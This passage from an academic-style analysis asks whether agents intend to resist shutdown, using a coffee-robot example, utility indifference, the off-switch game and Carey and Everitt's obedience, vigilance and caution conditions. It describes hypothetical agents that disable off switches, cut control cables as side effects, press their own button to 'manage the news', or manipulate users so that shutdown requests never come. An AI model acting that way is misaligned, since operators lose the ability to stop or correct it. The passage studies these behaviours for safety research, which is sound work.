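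The definition gives a different result for overriding the operator. When the probability of a press is 0.02, there is only a 2 per cent chance that the robot will override one. Clause (b) doesn't change this, because the robot aims to arrive without delay, and it overrides a press on only 2 per cent of the occasions when it succeeds. So the robot obliquely intends to disable the switch but not to override the operator, although it is certain to override the operator if the operator presses the button. A definition for use with off switches would need a third clause about what is nearly certain to happen if someone gives the order to stop.

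The definition also covers many trivial results. Ashton notes the slightly strange consequence that the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping. Similarly, the robot obliquely intends to leave wheel marks on the ramp. This is tolerable in criminal law, where intention matters only for particular results, such as death. A robot's designer would likewise need a list of results that matter, including a disabled off switch.

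Side effects that are merely likely fall outside the definition. Suppose the cable is well protected, and the robot's wheels cut it on only one trip in ten. At a confidence level of 0.95, the robot doesn't obliquely intend to cut it on any particular trip. But over a month of 30 trips, the chance of at least one cut is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent, so the robot does obliquely intend a cut if we judge the whole month's policy as a single action. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* makes the same point about automation in discussing recklessness, a lower level of fault that consists in consciously taking an unreasonable risk.

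### The failure test

Oblique intention extends liability to side effects without changing which effects are aims. The legal philosopher Antony Duff proposed a simple way to identify aims, known as the failure test. We imagine that the action doesn't have a given effect and ask whether the agent would then have failed in what it set out to do. The bomber would not have failed if the passengers had survived the explosion and the insurance company had still paid, but he would have failed if they had died and the company had refused to pay.

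The original coffee robot passes this test, as expected. It gives up 1 unit of utility to disable the switch, so if it cuts at its wire and the switch still works, its attempt has failed, even if the operator never presses the button and the coffee gets made.

On the ramp, the answer seems to be the opposite. If the robot's wheels roll over the cable without breaking it, the robot still arrives early, and we would not normally call the trip a failure. This is true whether the probability of a press is 0.02 or 0.10. The failure test therefore supports treating the cut cable as a bonus, even where the guarantee test counts it as intended.

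But the test relies on a prior understanding of what the agent set out to do. We called the trip a success only because we had already described it as an attempt to arrive early. People can usually distinguish failing from missing an extra benefit, but the robot has only its expected utility. If the cable survives, that utility falls by 1 when the probability of a press is 0.10 and by 0.2 when it is 0.02. If any fall counts as a failure, the robot intends to cut the cable in both cases. If a fall counts as a failure only when the long route would have been better, the robot intends to cut the cable in neither case, and we are back to asking whether it would have acted without the effect.

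Duff's fuller account of acting with an intention leaves the same gap. As Ashton and Franklin summarise it in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, the agent wants an outcome, believes that the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. They point out that this doesn't require planning, so it could apply to agents that learn by trial and error and have no model of the world. On the ramp, the robot meets the first two conditions at either probability, since a cut cable is useful to it and it expects the ramp to provide one. The dispute is over the third condition, since "because of that belief" can mean either that the robot would not have acted without the belief or that it would have acted on the belief alone. When the probability of a press is 0.10, only the second reading is true.

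### Impact incentives

A designer may not want to wait for this dispute to be settled. The switch stops working whether or not the robot intended to break it, so it would help to know in advance which variables a capable robot is likely to disturb for any reason.

Instrumental control incentives can't distinguish intended resistance from a side effect. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), which presents an early version of the theory, narrowed an older definition that included everything an agent would like to control. Under that older definition, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it could do nothing to bring that about. The paper kept only the variables through which the agent's decision can affect its utility. Critics then pointed out that an agent may also change other variables as a side effect,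 so the researchers added the word "instrumental" to the name to make the limit clear.

The extended version of the work, a chapter of Carey's thesis, adds impact incentives, which describe an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence helps it gain utility or is just a side effect. Bob has no instrumental control incentive on Alice's car, because its destruction doesn't affect his utility. But if his best option is to burn the garage, and that destroys the car, he has an impact incentive on it.

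In the cases considered so far, the robot on the ramp has both an instrumental control incentive and an impact incentive on the cable. Even when the probability of a press is only 0.02, the short route is worth 9.4 with the cable cut and would be worth 9.2 if the cable survived. If the operator never presses the button, the robot gains nothing from a broken cable, so the instrumental control incentive disappears. The impact incentive remains, because the short route is still worth 9.4, against 8 for the long one, and the robot still cuts the cable by taking it. The same would be true of a robot built to be indifferent to shutdown, as long as it still preferred to arrive early.

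Like oblique intention, impact incentives don't distinguish the cable from the wheel marks, so the designer has to decide which impacts matter and how much the robot should give up to avoid them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a standard for people that might serve as a starting point. Michael Walzer argued that those who cause harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end must be willing to accept extra risk, or forgo some benefit, to minimize the harm.

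The coffee robot doesn't meet this standard. Suppose a third route leaves the cable intact but causes a delay that lowers the route's value by 0.8. When the probability of a press is 0.02, this route is worth 9.8 − 0.8 = 9.0, so the robot still takes the ramp, which is worth 9.4. Under Definition 4.4, the cut cable is still a side effect, because guaranteeing no delay on the third route would make it worth 9.8. But the robot could have left the cable intact by using only 0.2 more in time and energy, and it gave no weight to the operator's loss of control. A penalty of more than 0.4 for cutting the cable would make it take the third route.

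## How the choice of variables, alternatives and beliefs changes the verdict

Whether the robot on the ramp intended to cut the cable depended on how likely the operator was to press the button, which is a fact about the robot's situation. The verdict can also depend on the modeler's choices about which effects get their own variables, which alternatives belong in the reference set, and whether the diagram shows the world as it is or as the robot believes it to be. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right.

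### One variable or two

They show this with the Loop Case, where the diverted trolley spares the five people only because it hits the man on the side track. Their diagram has separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies, and whether the trolley stops before it reaches the five. The hit causes both the death and the stop.

With the earlier utilities, diverting the trolley is worth 4 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the trolley is guaranteed to hit the man, he dies and the trolley stops whatever the bystander does. Doing nothing is then also worth 4, so the bystander has no reason to divert the trolley. If only the man's death is guaranteed, doing nothing is worth −1 because the five die as well, so the bystander still has a reason to divert it. The bystander therefore intends to hit the man but not to kill him.

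Suppose the diagram leaves out the hit, and the man's death stops the trolley. If his death were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 4, so the bystander intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this diagram suits someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. The diagram we used for Kamm's distinction, which has separate variables for the danger from in front and the danger from behind, gives another answer.

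| Variables in the diagram | Does he intend the hit? | Does he intend the death? |
|---|---|---|
| Danger from in front, danger from behind, hit, death | No | No |
| Hit, death, trolley stops | Yes | No |
| Death, trolley stops | Not in the diagram | Yes |

The same thing can happen with an off switch. Suppose the coffee robot's switch is also the emergency stop for every other machine in the building. Disabling it keeps the robot running if the operator presses the button, but also leaves the operators unable to stop any machine in the building. The robot's utility depends only on the coffee and the penalty of 1, so disabling the switch is still worth 9.

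| Guaranteed | Leave the switch |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| The switch is disabled | 10 |
| Operators can stop nothing, as a separate variable | 6 |
| Operators can stop nothing, merged with "switch disabled" | 10 |

If we model the loss of oversight as a separate variable, it has no path to the robot's utility. By the soundness theorem of Ward and colleagues, the robot then never intends the loss, however bad it is for the operators. If we merge the two variables, the robot intends the loss of oversight.

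Taken literally, the separate variable doesn't make sense. Operators who can stop nothing in the building can't stop the robot either, but the third row of the table assumes that they can. Two variables need to be separable, so that an intervention can fix one and leave the other free. The operators' inability to stop the robot therefore belongs in the same variable as the disabled switch, and the robot intends it. Their inability to stop the lift and the ovens can have its own variable and is a side effect.

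This division is useful to the operators. If they put the robot on its own circuit, it will cut that circuit and leave alone the emergency stop for the other machines. Someone who knew only that the robot "intended to destroy oversight of the building" might not think to try this.

### The problem of closeness

Separability doesn't always give an acceptable answer, though. Philosophers who discuss the doctrine of double effect call this the problem of closeness, and Chyrowicz (2023), in *Niebezpieczne związki*, traces it to an article by Philippa Foot. Foot imagines explorers trapped in a cave because a fat man is stuck in its mouth. They have dynamite, and they might say that they intend only to blast him out of the way and that his death is a side effect. The two effects are separable, since a man can be moved without being killed, but hardly anyone would accept the excuse.

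Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, raised the problem with the case of a bomber who attacks civilians to break the enemy's morale. The bomber needs the enemy to believe that the civilians are dead. His plan would work just as well if the civilians came back to life after the war, so it seems that he doesn't intend their actual deaths. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes the general worry that what looks like an intended bad effect may turn out to be an intended neutral effect and a closely connected bad effect that is merely foreseen.

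The verdict on this bomber depends on whether the causal diagram has an arrow from the civilians being dead to their looking dead. If the bombs make the civilians look dead and separately kill them, the deaths have no path to his utility and are a side effect. If the civilians look dead because they are dead, guaranteeing their deaths would give him what he wants without the bombs, so he intends to kill them. The second diagram is more realistic, but the same approach doesn't show that the explorers intend to kill the man, because his death isn't what clears the exit.

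For the off switch, we can often find out where the arrows in the causal graph go by inspecting the wiring. If the robot's stop signal passes through a central panel and the robot wrecks the panel, the panel's failure is a step towards staying on, and the robot intends it. If the robot instead cuts its own wire and the resulting short circuit destroys the panel, the panel's failure is a side effect.

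Other replies to the problem use more than the diagram. Michael Bratman compared a Terror Bomber, who targets civilians, with a Strategic Bomber, who attacks a munitions factory and foresees the same number of civilian deaths. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* traces the pair to cases in Anscombe and Bennett. Bratman treats an intention as a commitment that guides further planning, so if the civilians moved to another town, the Terror Bomber would have to change his target, while the Strategic Bomber would still attack the factory. Hills's *Intentions, Foreseen Consequences and the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2007) uses Bratman's conception to defend the doctrine.

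We could ask the same question about the robot. If somebody restored the emergency stop for the lift and the ovens the next morning, a robot whose only goal is to make coffee would not disable it again. This supports treating the loss of oversight over those machines as a side effect.

Warren Quinn's reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leads to a harsher verdict. Quinn counts harm as "direct" if it results from the agent deliberately involving the victims in something in order to benefit from their involvement, even if the harm itself is of no use to the agent. The explorers cause direct harm in this sense. The robot arguably does too, because it takes a power away from the operators in order to benefit from their not having it, and everything else they lose follows from that. But Quinn's category is wide enough to include the death of a soldier who throws himself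 on a grenade to shield others, which defenders of double effect usually treat as a side effect.

*What have I done?* rejects any theory of closeness and relies instead on our shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. Blowing a man to pieces counts as killing him, whatever the explorers say. This works well for familiar acts, but we share much less understanding of what a robot is doing when it disables a switch.

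According to the encyclopedia, no clear resolution of the problem of closeness has emerged. Someone who has to judge a robot in the meantime can run the guarantee test on each defensible diagram. If all the diagrams give the same verdict, the dispute about closeness doesn't affect the judgment.

### Compared with what?

The guarantee test also needs a reference set of alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the test can miss one of the agent's reasons if this set contains every other action the agent could have taken.

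In their example, a philanthropist called Daniel can fund one of two programmes. The first supports five schools and four clinics, and the second supports two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs him 1. The first programme is therefore worth 8, and he chooses it.

| Guaranteed | Second programme | Fund nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 |
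| Five schools | 9 | 5 |
| Four clinics | 5 | 4 |
| Both | 8 | 9 |

If the reference set contains both alternatives, guaranteeing the schools is enough to make Daniel switch to the second programme. The clinics are not in any minimal set, so he seems to intend to support only schools. If we compare his choice only with funding nothing, it takes both guarantees to make him switch, so he intends to support both, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the right answer.

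In another of their examples, what a man intends depends on the alternative considered, and both answers are reasonable. He chooses between two jobs that each pay $1,000. The first would also impress his girlfriend, and the second would also please his parents. He values the money at 5, impressing his girlfriend at 3, pleasing his parents at 2 and the work itself at −1. He takes the first job, which is worth 7 to him, over the second, which is worth 6. Compared with having no job, he intends to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, which explains why he took a job at all. Compared with taking the second job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, since he would have earned the money anyway, and this explains why he chose the first job over the second.

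Now suppose the coffee robot can also talk the operator out of pressing the button. Talking always works but takes time, which lowers the robot's utility by 2. Disabling the switch is worth 9, talking is worth 8, and doing neither is worth 6.

| Guaranteed | Talk the operator round | Do neither |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 6 |
| Running | 8 | 10 |

If talking is the only alternative, the robot doesn't disable the switch in order to stay on, because it would stay on either way. It disables the switch to save time. The robot does intend to stay on if the only alternative is neither talking nor disabling the switch. It also intends this if the reference set contains both alternatives, because guaranteeing that it keeps running raises the value of the best alternative to 10.

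A test for resistance to shutdown needs at least one alternative under which the operator can stop the robot. If the robot keeps running under every alternative in the reference set, guaranteeing that it runs can't change anything, so the test can't detect an intention to stay on. The robot's manufacturer might prefer the comparison with talking, and argue that the robot only chose the easier of two ways to stay on. But that comparison assumes the robot stays on, as the job-seeker assumed his salary, and whether the robot intended to stay on is what the operator is asking.

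Adding alternatives can create an intention as well as remove one, because a larger reference set makes condition (a) of Definition 4.4 easier to meet and condition (b) harder. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who can save either George or both Tom and Jim. Each life saved adds 10 to his utility, and making any rescue subtracts 1. Saving Tom and Jim would also ruin his new shoes, which would subtract another 10.5. He saves George, for a net utility of 9, because saving Tom and Jim would give him only 8.5.

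If the reference set contains only saving nobody, he intends only to save George. If we add saving Tom and Jim, that rescue would be worth 19 if his shoes were guaranteed to stay dry, so he also intends to keep his shoes dry. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that the reference set may need to include what society regards as the moral choice, as well as doing nothing.

### Resisting by carrying on

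For a robot that cuts a wire, doing nothing is a natural default. The right default is less clear for a robot that resists only by continuing its work. Suppose the coffee robot has no switch, and it hears the operator's order to stop but keeps making coffee.

If the default is to carry on working, we have nothing to compare the robot's action with, because the reference set can't include the action we are examining. We could instead compare carrying on with switching itself off. Carrying on is worth 10. Switching itself off is worth 0, but it would be worth 10 if we guaranteed that the robot kept running, so the robot counts as intending to keep running. But the same calculation applies when nobody has told the robot to stop, so any machine that could switch itself off would count as intending to stay on the whole time it was working.

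Comparing policies avoids this. Suppose the default policy is "carry on unless told to stop" and the order to stop comes with probability 0.4. Ignoring orders is worth 10 and the default is worth 6. If we guarantee that the robot keeps running when the order comes, the default is also worth 10. Guaranteeing it when no order comes changes nothing. Under Definition 6, the robot therefore intentionally keeps itself running only when someone has told it to stop.

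This default also fits Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's suggestion that people often compare an action with what everyone expects. We expect a coffee robot to work until someone with the authority to stop it does so. But the diagram doesn't show who has that authority. If a passing child shouts "stop", the owner may expect the robot to carry on, so the modeller has to decide whose orders count.

### Whose beliefs?

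An example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows why the test should use the agent's own beliefs. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him that way.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that Louis didn't even intend to run over the pedestrian, since he would have preferred not to. If he had instead driven at the pedestrian on purpose, in a fit of temper, he would have intended to hit the pedestrian but still not to kill his uncle. As Ward and colleagues explain, the pedestrian and the uncle are separate in Louis's model, although they are the same person. Here the agent's beliefs determine whether the diagram should have one variable or two.

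Two robots show what this means for shutdown. The tidy robot doesn't represent its off switch. It finds a wire across its path, mistakes it for rubbish and cuts it, losing 1 unit of utility instead of the 2 it would lose by going round. The wire belongs to the off switch, and the operator will press the button with probability 0.4. The misinformed robot cuts its wire to stay on, also losing 1 unit, without knowing that an electrician has already disconnected the switch.

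| Robot | Model | Cut the wire | Don't cut it | Don't cut it, running guaranteed | Does it intend to stay on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | Its own | 9 | 8 | 8 | No |
| Tidy | True | 9 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| Misinformed | Its own | 9 | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| Misinformed | True | 9 | 10 | 10 | No |

In the second row, a guarantee of running isn't enough by itself, but guaranteeing both running and a clear path makes not cutting worth 10, so running belongs to a minimal set. The last row has the same numbers as the earlier disconnected-switch case, where no guarantee of running could explain the cut.

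Using the true model gives the wrong verdict on both robots. It implies that the tidy robot deliberately resisted shutdown and that the misinformed robot did not intend to, even though the misinformed robot tried to resist and failed only because there was nothing left to disable. An investigator therefore needs to know what the robot believed, which is especially hard to find out when the agent is a language model.

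The tidy robot's ignorance doesn't settle who is to blame, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness separately from intention and allow it to depend on the beliefs the agent should have had. A doctor who never read the warnings about a drug can't escape blame by saying he expected no harm. The measure of blameworthiness starts from how much the action raised the probability of the bad outcome, and is lower if the alternative would have been more burdensome for the agent.

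The tidy robot raised the probability that a press would fail from 0 to 1 by cutting the wire. The cost of going round would have been only 1 higher. If N, the number that determines how far cost is an excuse, is 10, the robot's degree of blameworthiness is 1 × (10 − 1)/10 = 0.9. People might instead blame whoever left the switch out of the robot's model.

### Reading intention from probabilities

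A rival account does without both beliefs and utilities. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, look at how close an agent's policy comes to maximising the probability of an event. Let P_max and P_min be the highest and lowest probabilities of the event under any policy we allow for comparison, and let P_agent be its probability under the agent's actual policy. They define two quantities:

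agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Agency measures how much influence the agent had over the event, and the quotient measures how far it used that influence to bring the event about. In the experiment, when agency was at least 0.5, a quotient of at least 0.75 counted as evidence of intention, and a quotient of 0.25 or less counted as evidence against it. Anything else was inconclusive. For a sequence of moments, the overall quotient is an average that gives more weight to moments with more agency.

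The experiment simulated a car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. The quotient was 0.73, but agency was only 0.18, because the driver could do little to change the outcome. The researchers then varied the road surface, the truck and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 scenarios the quotient rose to 0.84 and agency just reached the threshold, so they concluded there was evidence of intention. A second driver's quotient was still near 0.53 after 100 scenarios, and a third driver's was 0.14.

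Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, explains that the first driver was programmed to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, the second to ignore pedestrians, and the third to drive cautiously. The method therefore ranked them correctly, but this is a modest test because it used three drivers built for the purpose and thresholds that Cano Córdoba describes as arbitrary.

The coffee robot example shows a weakness. Suppose the robot's only policies are to disable the switch or leave it alone. As before, disabling the switch makes a loud snap.

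| Event | Probability if it disables the switch | Probability if it leaves the switch | Agency | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot keeps running | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| The snap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the thresholds from the car experiment, there is evidence that the robot intended to make a noise, but not enough evidence that it intended to stay on. Scenarios in which the operator is more likely to press the button would raise the agency score for staying on. They wouldn't lower the score for making a noise, because the robot can't disable the switch without making one. To tell the two intentions apart, we would need a scenario in which the robot could disable the switch quietly.

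The choice of alternatives matters too. Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, to avoid comparing the drivers they studied with absurdly slow ones. If we allow a policy under which the coffee robot switches itself off, P_min for running falls to 0. Then, if the probability of a press is 0.02, a robot that leaves its switch alone has a quotient of 0.98, which counts as evidence that it intends to stay on.

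A robot that accidentally tears its wire loose with its elbow while reaching for a jar is certain to keep running, so its quotient is 1, the same as that of a robot that cuts the wire on purpose. Adding scenarios can help tell the two apart. If we move the jar to a low shelf, the clumsy robot leaves the wire intact and its quotient falls to 0, while the deliberate robot's stays at 1. With equal numbers of high and low shelves and the same agency in each scenario, the clumsy robot's average quotient is 0.5, which is inconclusive.

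Extra scenarios also help with the misinformed robot. When the switch is dead, the robot keeps running no matter what it does, so agency is 0 and the quotient is undefined. If we give it a live switch, it cuts the wire and its quotient is 1. But the tidy robot also has a quotient of 1 whenever the wire lies across its path, because the method doesn't represent what the robot believes the wire is.

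Cano Córdoba acknowledges this limit and claims only to find evidence of intention. The thesis gives the example of a self-driving car whose faulty camera reads speed limits of 30 as 80. The car speeds in slow zones only because it is trying to drive at the limit, but the method finds evidence of intentional speeding. Cano Córdoba replies that for other road users, such a systematic fault is functionally equivalent to speeding on purpose. That is a good reason to take the car off the road, but a mechanic still needs to know the difference, because a new camera would fix this car but not one built to speed.

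## Why an agent with no intention to resist may still not be stoppable

A designer can change the robot's utility to take away its reason for staying on. The best-known method is utility indifference, which gives an agent the same utility if the operator stops it as it would have got by continuing.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with an AI whose overseers hold a detonator in case it turns against them. An ordinary AI that planned to misbehave would first have to seize the detonator. An AI that valued an explosion as highly as its own success might still misbehave, but it would probably leave the detonator alone, because a plan that includes seizing it has more ways to fail.

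With this credit, the coffee robot gets 10 if it leaves its switch alone, either from the coffee or from the credit. It gets 9 if it disables the switch, whether or not the operator presses the button, so it leaves the switch alone. The robot now earns the same whether it keeps running or stops, so it no longer has the instrumental control incentive or the intention to stay on.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves that an agent will accept a loss to prevent a button press if its credit for stopping is too small, and to cause one if the credit is too large. If the coffee robot gets a fixed credit c for stopping, leaving the switch alone is worth 6 + 0.4c. If c is below 7.5, the robot disables the switch. If c is above about 11.7, it presses its own button, even though it loses 1 by doing so. If the robot lost only 0.1 by either act, c would have to lie between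 9.75 and about 10.2 for it to do neither.

The right amount also changes with the agent's prospects, so Soares and colleagues recalculate it for each action a:

credit(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here U_N is the utility of the task, and U_S is the utility that applies after a press and rewards shutting down. The first term compensates the agent for the task utility it misses, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from U_S. Their Theorem 4 states that such an agent will not give up any task utility to change the probability of a press.

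### The cable again

The indifferent robot still has to get to the kitchen. As before, the short route is worth 9.4. The long route is now worth 8 no matter how likely a button press is, so the robot always takes the short route and cuts the cable.

The robot cuts the cable without intending to. If we guaranteed that the long route had no delay, that route would be worth 10, and the robot would take it. If we instead guaranteed that the cable would be cut, the long route would still be worth 8. The cut cable therefore belongs to no minimal set, but the operator's button no longer works, just as if the robot had cut the cable on purpose.

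In the model of Soares and colleagues, an indifferent agent shuts itself down when it observes that the shutdown button has been pressed. Our robot never observes the press, because the signal would have come through the cable.

A penalty for failing to stop doesn't help. Suppose U_S subtracts 1,000 if the robot is still running after a press. On the short route, the robot expects to lose 1,000 after a press, so its credit rises to 1,009.4 and its total is still 9.4. More generally, by Theorem 6, the agent prefers an action that is slightly better for its task, however badly that action damages its ability to shut down. For the same reason, our robot would not give up even 0.01 of utility to mend a loose cable.

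Indifference can also create a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose the espresso machine is as likely to be broken as working, and the robot can fit a free device that presses its own button whenever the machine is broken. Without the device, the robot expects 5. With it, the button stays unpressed only when the machine works, so the value of continuing, given no press, is 10. The robot is credited with 10 even when the machine is broken, so it fits the device. Soares and colleagues, who give a version of this example with a coin toss, call this behavior "managing the news".

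### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) reports that indifference removes the intent to influence the operator's instruction. The device that manages the news is an exception, at least for the formula above. But the paper's main point is that removing this intent would not be enough, because an indifferent agent may have no reason to preserve equipment that matters only during shutdown, to ensure that the human gives the right instruction, or to avoid creating other agents that won't stop.

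They therefore define what the operator needs without mentioning intention. In their model, the agent acts, the human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent responds. The utility in the model is now the human's, with 0 as a neutral level. A policy is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. The "do" means that we intervene to make the request, so the agent must stop even for requests that the human would never actually make.
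- **Vigilance:** under the agent's policy, the human always requests shutdown when, given what they know, stopping has a higher expected utility than continuing.
- **Caution:** E[U if the agent shuts down] ≥ 0.

The short route fails the first condition whether the robot cut the cable on purpose or by accident, because the robot keeps running even if we make the operator press the button. The second condition rules out an agent that hides what it is doing so that nobody thinks to stop it. The third rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable, for example by rewiring the building so that the heating fails when the agent stops.

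Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable policy never gives the human negative expected utility. Whenever stopping would be better, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So the policy is at least as good as always stopping, and caution means that always stopping has an expected utility of at least 0.

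An agent might instead work out for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt call a policy "shutdown aligned" if the agent stops whenever stopping would be better, whether or not anyone asks. Their example is a chatbot whose user is equally likely to value its conversation at 1 or at −1. One version leaves the user alone and does what they ask. Another manipulates the user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. Both stop at the right times and give the user an expected utility of 0.5, but the second is not obedient.

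Every shutdown instructable policy is also shutdown aligned, but the reverse holds only under extra assumptions. The agent must be cautious, must not always shut down, and must be able to shut itself down reliably. It must also be unsure enough of the human's values that stopping might be better if the human asks it to stop or isn't vigilant. Even then, the agent is only weakly instructable, meaning that it obeys the requests the human actually makes.

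The two chatbots differ when users change their minds. If a user came to care only about being obeyed, the manipulative chatbot would be worth −1, which is worse than having no chatbot. A policy is "non-obstructive" if it is still at least as good as shutdown after such a change in the human's values and behaviour. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance; shutdown alignment does not guarantee non-obstruction under those changes.

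### Giving the agent a reason to keep the switch

Utility indifference can produce a weakly instructable policy, but Carey and Everitt need four assumptions to prove it:

1. Whatever the agent does first to pursue its task as if no request could come, the human stays vigilant.
2. After any such first step, the agent can still obey.
3. Both instructions have some probability under every policy.
4. Shutting down never has negative expected utility for the human.

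The ramp case violates the second assumption because the robot's best first step is to take the short route, after which it can't receive the order. Carey and Everitt also describe an AI that violates the first. It gains reward by manipulating its user, who then sometimes fails to request shutdown when shutdown is needed. The AI obeys every request it gets, but the user's expected utility is −0.25.

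They also examine causal indifference, which they credit to Jessica Taylor. The agent maximises its task utility under an intervention that prevents the request, plus its shutdown utility under an intervention that makes the request. It can't gain by changing the probability of a request, but it has to be ready for one. Suppose the shutdown utility is −k if the robot keeps running and 0 if it stops. The short route is worth 9.4 − k and the long one 8, so the robot takes the long route and spares the cable if k is above 1.4. Under the guarantee test, it even takes the long route in order to keep the cable intact. The robot also no longer gains anything from the device that managed the news.

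Causal indifference needs weaker assumptions about the agent's ability to obey, since it only requires that some obedient policy exists. But Carey and Everitt still have to assume that the resulting policy is cautious and keeps the human vigilant, and the manipulative AI behaves just as badly under this method. *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* points out that an agent that plans as if the button will stay up may also plan for what people do when they find they can't press it. If they would use bombs instead, the agent has a reason to stop them, perhaps by manipulating them.

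A different approach gives the agent a reason to value the operator's judgement. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the robot is uncertain about what the human wants, so an attempt to switch it off gives it useful information. Suppose making coffee is worth 10 to our robot if the operator wants it and −10 if not, and the operator presses the button only when they don't want it. If the probability of a press is 0.4, the short route is worth 6 − 4 − 0.6 = 1.4 and the long route is worth 6 − 2 = 4, so the robot protects the cable.

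But if the robot thinks the probability of being wrong is 0.02, the short route is worth 9 and the long one 7.8, so it cuts the cable again. It protects the switch only if it thinks that probability is at least 0.14. *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains that deference can fail because the agent is overconfident in this way, or because the human's decisions are a poor guide to what they want. An agent with another source of the same information might also disable the switch first, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

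In Carey and Everitt's algorithm, the agent maximises its task reward using only policies that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. If any such policy exists, the chosen policy is shutdown instructable by definition. For our robot, obedience alone rules out the short route, however much time it saves.

Vigilance and caution are difficult to ensure because both depend on the human's true utility function. A designer who knew that function could tell the agent to maximise it, but an off switch is meant to protect people when the designer has got the function wrong. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits to help the human stay vigilant, or rewarding actions with small or reversible effects to encourage caution. They leave open whether these would be close enough.

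An agent can obey a shutdown command without knowing human values, but it must understand what counts as shutting down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a separate reward for keeping the switch working and ranks it above the task, so no amount of time saved on the task could outweigh the reward lost by cutting the switch's cable.

### Is intention the right target?

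The argument for targeting intention is that an agent that intends to resist shutdown will adapt to whatever the operator does. Soares and colleagues argue that if we penalise an agent for blocking its shutdown button, it still has a reason to look for ways to resist that the penalty doesn't cover. They think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", and would rather remove its reason to resist.

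In the coffee robot example, suppose there is a 0.4 probability that the button will be pressed. An electrician moves the cable off the ramp, but the robot can still go over and cut it for a penalty of 1.

| Robot | Short route, cable left alone | Short route, cable cut on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Indifferent | 9.4 | 8.4 |

Moving the cable is enough to protect it from the indifferent robot. The ordinary robot goes and cuts it in its new place.

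The opposing view is that an operator needs a switch that works, regardless of whether anyone meant to break it. Carey and Everitt also argue that their definition is easier to test than one based on intention, because the tester doesn't need access to the agent's internals or have to assume that the agent maximises utility. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects for a similar reason, but acknowledges that intention remains essential where an AI's adversarial goals are explicit or its reasoning suggests strategic manipulation.

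Statements of the shutdown problem also differ on this point. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) asks for agents that shut down when someone presses the button and that don't *try* to prevent or cause the press. The indifferent robot with the cut cable meets the second requirement but not the first. Arbital's *Utility indifference* also asks for an AI that wants to preserve the button.

Carey suggests a way to choose between ruling out an intention and ruling out an effect. If we worry that a recommender system will manipulate its users' tastes, the intention is the problem, since we don't mind tastes changing for other reasons. But if we know how a variable ought to behave, as we clearly do with an off switch, we may want to prevent any departure from that, intended or not.

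Carey also shows that whether a program has an incentive can depend on how we model it. Some learning programs estimate the future reward from each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. If we model such a program as pursuing reward, it has an incentive to influence its future surroundings. If we model it as pursuing the highest estimate, the same influence counts as a side effect, although it may be just as harmful.

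Removing an agent's intention to resist shutdown may not be enough if its off switch breaks easily by accident. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines a variable as "stable" if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. A stable variable can still be easy to change on purpose, like a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives use as a mallet. Removing an agent's incentive to control a variable makes the agent safe only if the variable is stable. The paper tested this on a simulated recommender system whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Removing the system's incentive to shape users' preferences slowed the change in those preferences but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some change.

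A robot could accidentally break a cable lying across a ramp, so the operator needs a robot with a reason to avoid the cable. If the cable ran behind a locked panel, where nothing would break it by accident, a robot that was indifferent to it might be enough.

The requirement for an off switch should be that it works, but the robot's intentions help to predict how long the switch will keep working. A robot that saws at the switch's armoured wire, wrongly believing that it can cut through, still stops whenever the operator presses the button. It meets the obedience condition for now, but may not once it has a better saw.

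## Inferring an intention from behaviour

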